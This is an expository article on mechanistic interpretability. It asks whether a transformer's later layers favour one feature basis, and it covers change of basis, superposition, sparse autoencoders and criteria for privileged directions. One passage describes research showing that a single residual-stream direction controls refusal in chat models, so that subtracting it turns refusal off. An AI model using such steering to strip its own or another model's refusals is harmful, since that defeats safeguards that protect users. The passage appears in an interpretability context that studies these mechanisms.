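# Can a Network's Later Layers Single Out a Feature Basis? Linear Readouts, Change of Basis and Nonlinearities

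## Activations, features and the layers that read them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Between one layer and the next, it holds a list of numbers called an activation vector, which the later layers use to compute the output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain trained networks by their internal quantities. Much of it rests on the idea that the meaningful parts of an activation vector are directions. One direction might represent "this text is in French" and another "the subject is plural", each present to some degree on a given input. Researchers often loosely call such a set of directions a feature basis, but many different sets can describe the same activation vectors. The question here, which takes some linear algebra to state precisely, is whether the later layers single out one of these sets.

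### Vectors, matrices and a change of basis

Suppose a layer holds only two numbers, and for some input they are x = (3, 1). We can draw x as an arrow that ends three units to the right and one unit up. A real layer holds d numbers, where d is in the hundreds or thousands, and the space of all possible arrows is called the activation space.

A matrix W acts on the activation vector x by taking the inner product of each row with x, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If x = (3, 1) and W has the rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1), then Wx has the entries 1·3 + 2·1 = 5 and −1·3 + 1·1 = −2. Each row is a reading direction, and the corresponding entry of Wx is how far x extends along that direction, multiplied by the length of the row. A reader is a component that takes the activation vector as input, and a linear reader computes only Wx.

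A basis is a set of directions from which one can build every vector in the space in exactly one way. The usual basis of the plane is (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in it the vector x = (3, 1) has coordinates 3 and 1. The vectors b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (1, 1) also form a basis. In this basis x has coordinates (2, 1), because x = 2b₁ + 1b₂. The matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) converts the old coordinates into the new ones, and its inverse M⁻¹, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), converts them back. A matrix with an inverse loses no information. A matrix whose rows are both (1, 1) has no inverse. It sends both (3, 1) and (1, 3) to (4, 4), so no later step can recover which of the two was the input.

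M turns b₁ and b₂, which are 45° apart, into perpendicular vectors, and it shortens x from √10 to √5. An orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or a reflection, would preserve all lengths and angles. Some parts of a network depend on the length of the activation vector, so being free to rotate that vector does not imply being free to apply any invertible matrix to it.

We can also apply M to the network itself, not just to our description of it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that multiplying a word embedding by M and the weights that follow by M⁻¹ produces an identical model with different coordinates. This kind of change is called a reparameterization.

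### How a transformer block uses the residual stream

A transformer language model, the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps one activation vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, called the residual stream, as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It may have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A 200-million-parameter model studied in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) has 1,280.

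A standard block contains an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). With normalization left out for the moment, the block updates the stream in two additions:

x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention layer also uses the vectors at other positions, while the MLP processes each position separately. In both layers, a linear map reads from the stream, the layer applies a nonlinear operation, and another linear map adds the result back. Elhage and colleagues remark that a stream that is linear throughout is unusual among neural networks, since even ResNets, the most similar widely used networks, apply nonlinear functions on the stream itself or wherever a layer reads from it.

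The MLP is the easier of the two to write down. In its original form it computes

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Each row of W₁ is the reading direction of one neuron, and b₁ shifts the neuron's input. The activation function σ then acts on each neuron's input separately. In the original transformer, σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose W₁ is the matrix W from the example above and b₁ is zero. The two neurons receive 5 and −2, the ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and the layer adds five times the first column of W₂, plus the constant b₂, to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Llama 3 and other recent models use gated versions of this block, which also read and write through matrices.

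Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies the stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. These vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers. To score how much position t should draw on position s, the head takes the inner product of the query at t with the key at s and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix writes the average into the stream. If the weights are held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the stream.

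The network ends with a second softmax. The unembedding matrix maps the final stream to one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Normalization comes just before each layer's read. RMSNorm divides the activation vector x by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry, and multiplies the result by a learned scale. For x = (3, 1) the root mean square is √5, or about 2.24, so the layer receives (1.34, 0.45) before scaling. LayerNorm, the older variant, also subtracts the average of the entries. Descriptions of transformers often omit normalization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, drops it from its notation on the grounds that, for a fixed input, most of it folds into the neighbouring matrices and leaves only a scalar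 factor. That factor changes from one input to the next, so the read is linear in the normalized vector but linear in x only up to that factor.

### Features as directions

A representation is linear, in the terms of Elhage and colleagues, if each feature of the input has its own direction in activation space and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

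x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Here fᵢ is a feature direction and aᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present. The values aᵢ may depend on the input in very complicated ways. Only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, has to be linear. In the classic example, from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

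Such directions can affect a model's behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a finding by Arditi and colleagues that, in several publicly released chat models, a single direction in the residual stream predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only structure that represents it, or fully explain how the model represents it. They also list representations that do not fit the hypothesis that features are directions, which they regard as a useful approximation in some settings, not a law.

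### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Language models seem to represent far more properties than that. The residual stream also carries what the layers compute, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the blocks so far contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This is possible because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d.

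Features whose directions are not orthogonal interfere with each other. Levine gives the example of five unit directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon with neighbours 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both active with value 1, an inner product with either direction returns 1.31 instead of 1, because the neighbour contributes the cosine of 72°. An error of this size does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent on most inputs, because neighbours are then seldom active together.

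A nonlinear reader can sometimes remove the interference entirely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three unit directions at 120° to one another and feature values that are never negative. When one feature is active with value 1, inner products with the three directions give 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero and recovers the feature exactly. When all three features are equally active, the directions cancel and give the same zero vector as when no features are active, so no reader can distinguish the two cases.

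Small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store additional ones along overlapping directions. Without the ReLU, they never did this, however sparse the features were.

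Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence is that many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated properties, but this can happen without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features that lie along the coordinate axes and rotate them by 45°. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other.

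### Dictionaries, codes and sparse autoencoders

We can write x = Da, where the columns of the matrix D, the dictionary, are the proposed feature directions and the vector a, the code, holds their coefficients. If D has exactly d columns and they are independent, it is a basis and every x has exactly one code. An overcomplete dictionary has more columns than dimensions, so it is not a basis and codes are not unique. For example, the three directions at 120° add up to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same vector. Claiming that a network favours certain coordinate axes is therefore different from claiming that it favours a certain dictionary.

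In a trained network nobody knows D or a in advance. What researchers have is a large sample of activation vectors, and they look for a dictionary that can rebuild all of them from sparse codes, with only a few non-zero coefficients at a time. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on the recorded activations. Its encoder computes a code from the activation vector, usually as

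a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

and its decoder multiplies that code by D to give a reconstruction. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

averaged over the sample. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, and the constant λ sets how heavily it counts. Counting the non-zero coefficients would express the aim more directly, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The columns of D usually have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening the columns to match. A popular variant dispenses with the penalty and simply keeps the k largest coefficients for each input, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

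Training produces a dictionary with several times as many entries as the space has dimensions, plus a sparse code for every activation vector. At eight entries per dimension, a stream of 1,280 dimensions would get a dictionary of 10,240 directions. Researchers try to name an entry by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. The entries are often easier to interpret than single neurons. But the training objective above includes only the activation vectors and their codes, not the layers that will read those vectors.

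### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Writing the same activation vectors with another dictionary and code redescribes them without changing the network, and a good reconstruction cannot show which description is right. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points, learn substantially different dictionaries, with often fewer than half of the features recurring. They recommend presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

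Entries that look meaningful don't settle the matter either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were random or stayed close to a random start. These baselines scored 0.87 on a measure of interpretability, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. If a dictionary of largely random directions can score that well, a high score is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the directions the network uses.

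Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, describe a case in which sparsity favours the wrong features. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape independently. One dictionary has entries for blue, red, square and circle, and uses two of them for every object. Another has an entry for each whole object and uses one at a time. Both reconstruct the activation vectors perfectly. An SAE with four entries will learn the second dictionary because it is sparser, even though no later layer treats "blue square" as a unit. The SAE has then learned what Chughtai and Bushnaq call features of the activations rather than features of the model.

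When two dictionaries fit the data equally well, one proposed remedy is to draw on information about how the model uses its activations, either from other layers or from the weights. The hope is that the network's later computation will distinguish between the dictionaries. In a transformer, though, every read of the activations begins with multiplication by a matrix, which can absorb any invertible change of basis. If the later computation does single out some directions, it must do so through the normalization, the activation functions or the softmax.

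## The argument that linear readers leave the basis undetermined

The claim that a transformer's residual stream has no preferred set of directions rests on a few lines of linear algebra. The argument has three premises:

1. Later layers receive the activation vector x only as Wx, for one matrix W or another.
2. For any invertible matrix M, a network that holds Mx where the original holds x, and reads it with WM⁻¹ where the original uses W, gets the same result.
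3. Nothing else about the computation distinguishes the two networks.

On this argument, no direction is special to the computation. If a direction f plays some role in the original network, Mf plays the same role in the transformed network. Any non-zero vector g can therefore play that role, since there is an invertible M with Mf = g.

### The proof and its conditions

The second premise follows from regrouping a product:

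(WM⁻¹)(Mx) = W(M⁻¹M)x = Wx.

Cain (2026) states this as a proposition about one hidden layer and the linear layer that follows it, in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. In a transformer, the earlier layers also have to produce Mx, which is possible because the residual stream is a sum and M distributes over sums. If x = e + o₁ + o₂, where e is the embedding and o₁ and o₂ are layer outputs, then Mx = Me + Mo₁ + Mo₂. The change can be done by multiplying the embedding matrix, and every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, by M, and replacing every matrix W that reads from the stream with WM⁻¹. If normalization is left out, each attention head and MLP then receives the same numbers as before. M must be the same at every depth because the stream carries x past each layer unchanged.

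Without the condition on writing, the argument would wrongly imply that MLP activations have no privileged basis. An MLP's second matrix, W₂, reads the neurons' outputs linearly, so those outputs satisfy the first premise. But they come from a nonlinear activation function. If that function is a ReLU, the outputs are never negative, whereas Mh can have negative entries even if h has none, so in general no choice of W₁ makes the neurons output Mh. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore restrict the argument to representations that are both written and read by purely linear operations. By that standard, they count token embeddings, the residual stream and attention vectors as having no privileged basis, and MLP activations as having one.

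The argument grew stronger over several papers from the AI company Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., December 2021) said only that one could rotate the residual stream by rotating every matrix that interacts with it. *Softmax Linear Units*, six months later, allowed any invertible M. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage et al., March 2023) applied an arbitrary full-rank linear transformation to the whole stream. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so only the later versions give a reason to distrust them. A similar problem was already known for word embeddings. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) points out that the training objective fixes the embeddings only up to an invertible matrix, but the cosine scores that researchers use to evaluate them stay the same only under rotations, reflections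 and uniform scaling.

One might wonder whether two equivalent networks could differ by something more complicated than a matrix. At the last layer they cannot, under fairly mild conditions. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models with hidden vectors x and x* of the same dimension and readout matrices W and W*, which produce the same scores on every input:

W*x* = Wx.

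Lee and Kondor assume that the vectors x span all d dimensions and that both matrices have rank d, so neither sends a non-zero vector to zero. Then W* has a left inverse, and multiplying both sides by it gives x* = Bx for a fixed matrix B. Similarly, x = Cx* for a fixed matrix C. Hence x = CBx for every input, and since the vectors x span the space, CB is the identity. So B is invertible, and it is the only matrix that relates the two models. If there are biases, the hidden vectors can also all be shifted by a constant. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which some M nearly aligns the hidden vectors if the scores are nearly equal. The error depends on how well the readout separates different directions.

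### Changing the network and changing the description

Reparameterization and re-description both replace one set of feature directions with another, but they change different things. In terms of x = Da, they amount to

reparameterization: Mx = (MD)a

re-description: x = (DB)(B⁻¹a).

Reparameterization changes the activations and the weights, and the dictionary changes with them. The code stays the same, so a feature with the value 3 on some input keeps that value. Re-description leaves the network unchanged and mixes the dictionary entries with an invertible matrix B, which has one row and one column for each entry. With an overcomplete dictionary, we can also add any vector n for which Dn = 0 to the code a.

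Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that a change of basis can preserve the codes of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) while changing its training objective. Suppose we multiply the recorded activations and the decoder by M on the left, and the encoder by M⁻¹ on the right. With the biases adjusted to match, every code stays the same. But the reconstruction error changes from x − Da to M(x − Da), where x is the original activation, D the original decoder and a the code. This preserves the length of every possible error only if M is orthogonal. Otherwise, an SAE trained on the new activations minimizes a different quantity and may not learn the dictionary MD. The sparsity penalty separately restricts how the code's entries can be mixed, because in general only reorderings and changes of sign leave it unchanged.

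The freedom to reparameterize does not show that one dictionary is as good as another. M pairs each entry of D with one entry of MD, so if D is the right dictionary for the first network, for whatever reason, then MD is the right one for the second. This does not tell us how D compares with other dictionaries for the first network.

Re-description raises that question directly, but a reader's output alone cannot settle it. A reader receives x, so f(x) is the same whether we write x as Da or as D′a′, however nonlinear the function f is. A reader can help us choose between dictionaries only indirectly, if its behaviour is simpler to describe in terms of some directions than others.

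### What linearity adds

One natural kind of simplicity is that features act separately. To test whether a reader f treats two vectors u and v separately, we can compare its response to both together with its response to each alone:

I(u, v) = f(u + v) − f(u) − f(v) + f(0).

The interaction between u and v is f(u + v) − f(u) − f(v) + f(0). For the function f(x) = x² of a single number, the interaction between 1 and 1 is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, so the effect of the pair exceeds the sum of the separate effects. For a linear reader with a bias, f(x) = Wx + b, the terms in W cancel, as do the four copies of b, so the interaction is zero for every u and v. Conversely, any continuous function whose interactions are all zero has the form Wx + b.

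It follows that for any dictionary with entries d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on,

f(Da) = b + a₁Wd₁ + a₂Wd₂ + a₃Wd₃ + …

With a linear reader, each dictionary entry has a fixed effect per unit of its coefficient, whatever else is active. This is true even of a random dictionary, so it is no evidence that the entries are the units the network works with. Finding the same property with a nonlinear reader would be some evidence that they are.

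Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, objects to defining a feature as any function of the input, because any mixture of features would then be a feature too. To Olah, a "car detector" seems importantly different from a "car and cat detector", which looks like an arbitrary mixture. That may well be right, but a linear reader gives no grounds for the distinction. Its response to the mixture is the sum of its responses to the parts, and its response to either part is also its response to the mixture minus its response to the other part.

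### Animals and dogs

A small example shows both kinds of change. Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents "animal" by p = (1, 0) and "dog" by c = (0, 1). A dog is also an animal, so its activation vector is x = p + c = (1, 1). A cat has no feature of its own here, so its activation vector is p. A linear reader with reading direction r = (2, −3) returns 2 for the cat and 2 − 3 = −1 for the dog.

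We can also describe the same vectors with the dictionary {p, p + c}, whose second entry stands for the whole dog. The dog's code changes from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the cat's stays (1, 0). The readouts compare as follows.

| Dictionary | Effect of first entry | Effect of second entry | Readout for the cat | Readout for the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p, c} | 2 | −3 | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| {p, p + c} | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

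In the first description, being an animal adds 2 and being a dog takes away a further 3. In the second, a generic animal contributes 2 and a dog contributes −1. Both accounts are sums of separate effects and they agree on every input, so this reader cannot show whether the model represents a dog as an animal with something added or as a unit of its own. (Once an activation function follows the readout, the effects need not add up in either dictionary.)

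Next, we reparameterize the network with the matrix M whose rows are (2, 1) and (0, 1). The feature directions become Mp = (2, 0) and Mc = (1, 1), and the dog's vector becomes Mx = (3, 1). The inverse of M has rows (½, −½) and (0, 1), which turns the reading direction (2, −3) into (1, −4). The new readout for the dog is 1·3 − 4·1 = −1, the same as before. The separate feature readouts are also unchanged, at 2 for "animal" and −3 for "dog".

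The cosine between the two features has changed. It was 0, since p and c are perpendicular, and it is now 2/(2√2), or about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45°. In the second dictionary, p and p + c are also 45° apart, but there the dog's code changed and the network stayed the same, whereas here the network has changed and the dog's code is still (1, 1).

### Which measurements survive

Reparameterization preserves inner products between readers and features, but it can change the cosine between two features or between a reader and a feature. In the example, the cosine between the reading direction and "animal" falls from 0.55 to 0.24, although the readout is 2 both times. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how features and reading directions transform. A feature f becomes Mf, while a reading direction r, written as a column, becomes M⁻ᵀr. These two rules coincide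 only when M is orthogonal, but it is easy to treat features and reading directions as the same kind of object because computers store both as lists of d numbers.

The following table sorts some common measurements by the transformations that leave them unchanged, largely following an audit by Yao and colleagues.

| Measurement | Transformations that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|
| Readout of a feature; number of independent directions in a set of activations | Every invertible M |
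| Cosine between two features; nearest neighbours | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling |
| Length of a vector; distance between activations; SAE reconstruction error | Rotations and reflections |

The connections between layers belong in the first row. If an earlier layer writes with the matrix W_out and a later one reads with W_in, the product W_in W_out describes how strongly each unit of the first feeds each unit of the second. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. The change of basis M leaves them unchanged, since W_in M⁻¹ M W_out = W_in W_out. But an invariant quantity can still be uninformative. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, warns that large virtual weights can connect components that are never active together in real data, and so suggest a function that the network doesn't perform.

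Cain measured how much a hidden layer's geometry can change while the network's function stays fixed. In a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, Cain inserted an invertible matrix after the hidden layer and compensated for it in the final classifier. The network's scores changed by at most 0.000015 and every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after, dividing the number in both lists by the number in either. The average was 0.72, or about eight neighbours in common. A convolutional network trained on small photographs gave almost the same overlap, but its cosines changed less, by 0.05 on average. Because these experiments change the network by adding a matrix, they confirm the algebra of linear reading but don't show that ordinary training would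 produce the altered geometry.

Interventions can depend on the coordinates too. A common way to test a feature is to delete it by subtracting from x its perpendicular projection onto the feature direction. In the original network, deleting "animal" from the dog leaves (0, 1), and the reader returns −3. In the reparameterized network, deleting (2, 0) from (3, 1) also leaves (0, 1), but the reader now returns −4. The same test gives different answers for two networks that compute the same function, because directions that are perpendicular in one coordinate system need not be perpendicular in the other. Translated back into the original coordinates, the second deletion removes 1.5 units of "animal", while the first removes one. Adding a feature depends less on the coordinates. Adding p in the first network, or Mp in the second, raises the readout by 2. But if a researcher first rescales Mp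 to length 1, as is common, the increase is only 1. The study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues used both kinds of intervention. Yao and colleagues argue that the two place different requirements on the vector, because its length matters when one adds it but not when one projects it out.

One could avoid these ambiguities by choosing an inner product and stating the choice. Cain discusses whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. Park and colleagues chose an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the model's output probabilities are the same whatever invertible matrix one uses to re-express its vectors, so the outputs alone give no reason to prefer Park and colleagues' choice. Yao and colleagues cite a further objection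 by Golechha and colleagues, that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Even an agreed inner product fixes only lengths and angles, which every rotation preserves, so it doesn't pick out a basis.

### Objections to the premises

An obvious reply is that a trained network has particular weights, so its reading directions are definite vectors. An interpretability researcher studies that network, not the infinitely many others that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that a property which varies among equivalent networks belongs to the weights and the training that produced them, not to the function. Anyone who claims that the property isn't specific to one training run has to show that it recurs in others.

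The reply also shows that the conclusion is exaggerated, because a linear reader can treat some directions differently from others. The reader r = (2, −3) returns zero for the direction (3, 2), so adding any multiple of (3, 2) to x doesn't change its output. Reparameterization preserves this, since M turns (3, 2) into (8, 2) and the new reader (1, −4) returns zero for that as well. Lee and Kondor remove these directions before they compare models, and they prove that what remains is the same, up to a unique linear map, in any two models whose linear probes measure the same properties. So linear readers can single out the subspace on which they all return zero, but not a basis for the rest. In a transformer that subspace may contain only the zero vector, since an MLP usually has more neurons than the stream has dimensions.

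Another objection, to the third premise, comes from training. Weight decay, a common part of training, penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which can differ between equivalent networks. In the example, the squared length of the reading direction rises from 13 to 17. If p and c are columns of an embedding matrix, the squared length of p rises from 1 to 4 and that of c from 1 to 2. Training with weight decay would therefore favour the original network over the reparameterized one.

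How much freedom such a penalty leaves depends on where it applies. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for a linear recommender model, which predicts users' choices from the product of two learned matrices. If the penalty falls on the product, rescaling any hidden dimension leaves the training objective unchanged. In one version of the model, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. If the penalty falls on each matrix separately, as weight decay does, only rotations and reflections remain free, so the cosines are unique, though the paper leaves open whether they are the best measure of similarity. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the problem is the training objective rather than the cosine, since training embeddings to have length 1 also removes the freedom to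 rescale.

Noise has a similar effect to weight decay. If every entry of x carries independent noise of variance s², the readout has a variance of 13s² in the original example and 17s² after the reparameterization. The two networks give the same output without noise, but the original is less sensitive to it. A rotation would again leave the variance unchanged. It would matter, however, for noise that acts on the coordinates one by one, such as dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training.

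Finite precision limits how extreme M can be. If M stretches one direction by a factor of a billion, rounding errors in that direction can outweigh everything else. For rotations, the effect is negligible. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices of a trained language model by a random rotation, after replacing its normalization with a version that any rotation leaves intact. On average, the rotation made the test loss slightly worse, but the change was tiny compared with the loss of about 3.02 and much smaller than the variation between models trained from different random starting points.

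Weight decay, equal noise and rounding therefore narrow the acceptable changes of basis from all invertible matrices to roughly the rotations and reflections. This gives lengths and angles some meaning but doesn't select a basis, because an orthogonal transformation can still map any direction to any other. The optimizer may also affect the coordinates of a trained network, but that is a fact about how the weights were learned, not about the function they compute.

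Other objections concern the first premise, that later layers receive only Wx. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, caution that a full transformer block with LayerNorm, biases and MLP nonlinearities does not permit arbitrary changes of basis in the stream. If the weights may change along with the activations, only LayerNorm restricts these changes, because it depends on the length of x and acts before any matrix can undo M. The MLP's first matrix can cancel M before the activation function acts, and the bias that the MLP adds to the stream becomes Mb₂.

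The activation function does, however, rule out the stronger conclusion that later layers treat all dictionaries alike. If everything after the stream were linear, with another matrix V applied to Wx, we could also replace W by NW and V by VN⁻¹ for any invertible N without changing the output. The rows of W would then be arbitrary, and if we could change coordinates on both sides of W, only its rank would stay fixed. With an activation function between W and V, most choices of N would change the output, so the function depends on the individual rows of W. M can still change how we write those rows, but not what each neuron receives from each feature. And since an MLP is not linear in x, the interaction between two feature directions can be zero for the entries of one dictionary and nonzero for those of another.

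## What it means for a direction to be privileged

Because activation functions follow the linear readout, later layers can treat some directions differently from others. Researchers call such directions privileged, but they use the word for several properties that are worth distinguishing. It can refer to a property of the architecture, the training procedure, the statistics of the activations or the response of later layers.

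### Four criteria

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) calls a basis privileged if the architecture makes its directions special, for example by applying an activation function to each coordinate separately. A layer's symmetry group, the set of reparameterizations it allows, makes this precise. If the group can send a direction v to any other direction, the architecture does not distinguish v. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists the group for a transformer with RMSNorm, ReLU neurons and no biases. In the residual stream, the group includes every rotation, so no direction is privileged. In the MLP's hidden layer, it includes only reorderings of the neurons and positive rescalings of each one. These can send one neuron's axis to another's but never to a mixture of two, so the neuron axes are privileged.

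Training can favour some directions over others even when the architecture treats them all alike. Plain gradient descent does not do this on a rotation-symmetric architecture, because rotating the initial weights rotates every later step with them, and independent Gaussian initial weights are equally likely in every orientation. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, scales the update of each weight separately, so its steps depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. According to *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent removes the privileged basis from the residual stream without any change to the architecture. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) lists initialization, regularization and the structure of the output layer among other possible sources of a privileged basis.

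The statistical criterion depends only on recorded activations. A direction meets it if the activations are distributed differently along that direction than along a generic one. They may vary more, have heavier tails or correlate better with the activations of another model. Principal component analysis (PCA), for instance, finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Such a difference may have any cause, and later layers may or may not use it.

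To test how later layers respond, a researcher replaces x with x + v, runs the rest of the network and measures how much its later activations or output change. The direction of v is privileged if the change differs from what equally long perturbations in generic directions produce. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A perturbation along either of two feature directions should have more effect than an equally long perturbation along a mixture of them, after allowing for how sensitive the network is to each direction. This is because a network that computes in superposition has to suppress interference and still react to features.

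Some authors use "privileged" to describe regions of activation space rather than directions. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that transformer layers deform the space differently around natural activations than around synthetic ones. This difference distinguishes a region, but does not show which directions within it are privileged.

### Meeting one criterion and not another

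In Bird's experiments, the architectural criterion held before the statistical one did. Bird trained autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them, with activation functions whose preferred directions seldom coincided with the coordinate axes. To test for clustering, Bird swept a cone, extending about 26° on each side of its centre, through the planes spanned by pairs of preferred directions and counted the activation vectors inside it. The untrained networks showed no clustering. After training, activations clustered around some of the preferred directions or their opposites, but not around the coordinate axes. Bird analysed a layer with no activation function before it, so the function could not have pushed the vectors there directly. Clustering need not mean that each direction represents one feature. Elhage and colleagues stress that an architecturally privileged basis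 does not guarantee that features align with it, and only makes it sensible to ask whether they do.

The architecture gives the coordinates of the residual stream at most a minor role, yet they are statistically unusual. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, studied 12 language models from six families. For each unit of one model, they found the coordinate of another model that correlated best with it on part of a set of 627 sentences, then measured the correlation on the held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 in the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the models' own coordinates had the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. They also did better than rotated ones at matching brain scans of people reading the same sentences.

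Most of this preference comes from training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed and data order, the advantage over a random rotation averaged 0.003 before training (not significantly different from zero) and 0.014 after training. de Varda and colleagues distinguish an axis that recurs across models from one that corresponds to an interpretable feature. They tested for both and note that a privileged axis may still respond to several unrelated things.

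McCann's results seem to contradict this. McCann fitted an orthogonal matrix R to align the residual streams of pairs of Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds, and concluded that R is a uniformly random rotation. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant guess, but once R had rotated those activations, it did nearly as well as on its own model's. This is good evidence that different training runs end up in very different coordinates, but the evidence that the rotation is uniformly random is weaker. It rests on the eigenvalues of R and on its distance from the identity matrix, which was within 0.1% of the expected √(2·512) = 32. Rotating both models' coordinates by the same matrix Q would turn R into QRQ⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues and the same distance from the identity, so these two quantities carry no information about where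 the coordinate axes lie. For example, a matrix that only reshuffled the axes, leaving one in place, would be at a distance of 31.97. A weak preference for the coordinate axes, like the one de Varda and colleagues measured, is therefore compatible with McCann's results.

Principal components meet the statistical criterion because PCA selects them for their variance, but they don't necessarily meet the response criterion. In the language models that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested, neither the leading principal components nor random directions had any advantage over their mixtures.

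### The predicted token as a frame of reference

A privileged direction might also change from one token to the next. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, proposes one that depends on the model's prediction. The model predicts the token whose row in the unembedding matrix has the largest inner product with the final, normalized residual stream. Guda scales this row to length 1 and calls the result the prediction direction.

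The method removes the component along this direction from the residual stream at every layer, then applies PCA to what remains across a set of prompts. For interventions, the first group contains the 2 to 12 directions with the most variance and the next group contains 4 to 16 more, leaving thousands of dimensions in neither group.

Guda applied this to 18 models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. On questions with one-token answers, the high-variance group had an effective dimension of about 4 in the instruction-tuned models, and it did not grow with the width of the stream. Prompts formed tighter local clusters in this group than in the leftover dimensions. In all 30 combinations of model and prompt set, that contrast was steeper than in a control that ordered directions by variance without first removing the prediction direction.

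Guda also randomly rotated the activations within one group at a time while ten of the models generated text. Rotating the high-variance group changed the first generated token on 64% of prompts, and rotating the next group changed it on 28%.

The frame is privileged mainly in the statistical sense, though Guda distinguishes this from the statistical privilege of coordinate axes. The frame does not meet the architectural criterion, because a change of basis can send any row of the unembedding matrix to any other direction. The rotations test how later layers respond, but only to directions constructed to be perpendicular to the prediction direction. Rotating a high-variance group would also normally move the activation vector further than rotating a random group of the same size, which could explain part of the effect.

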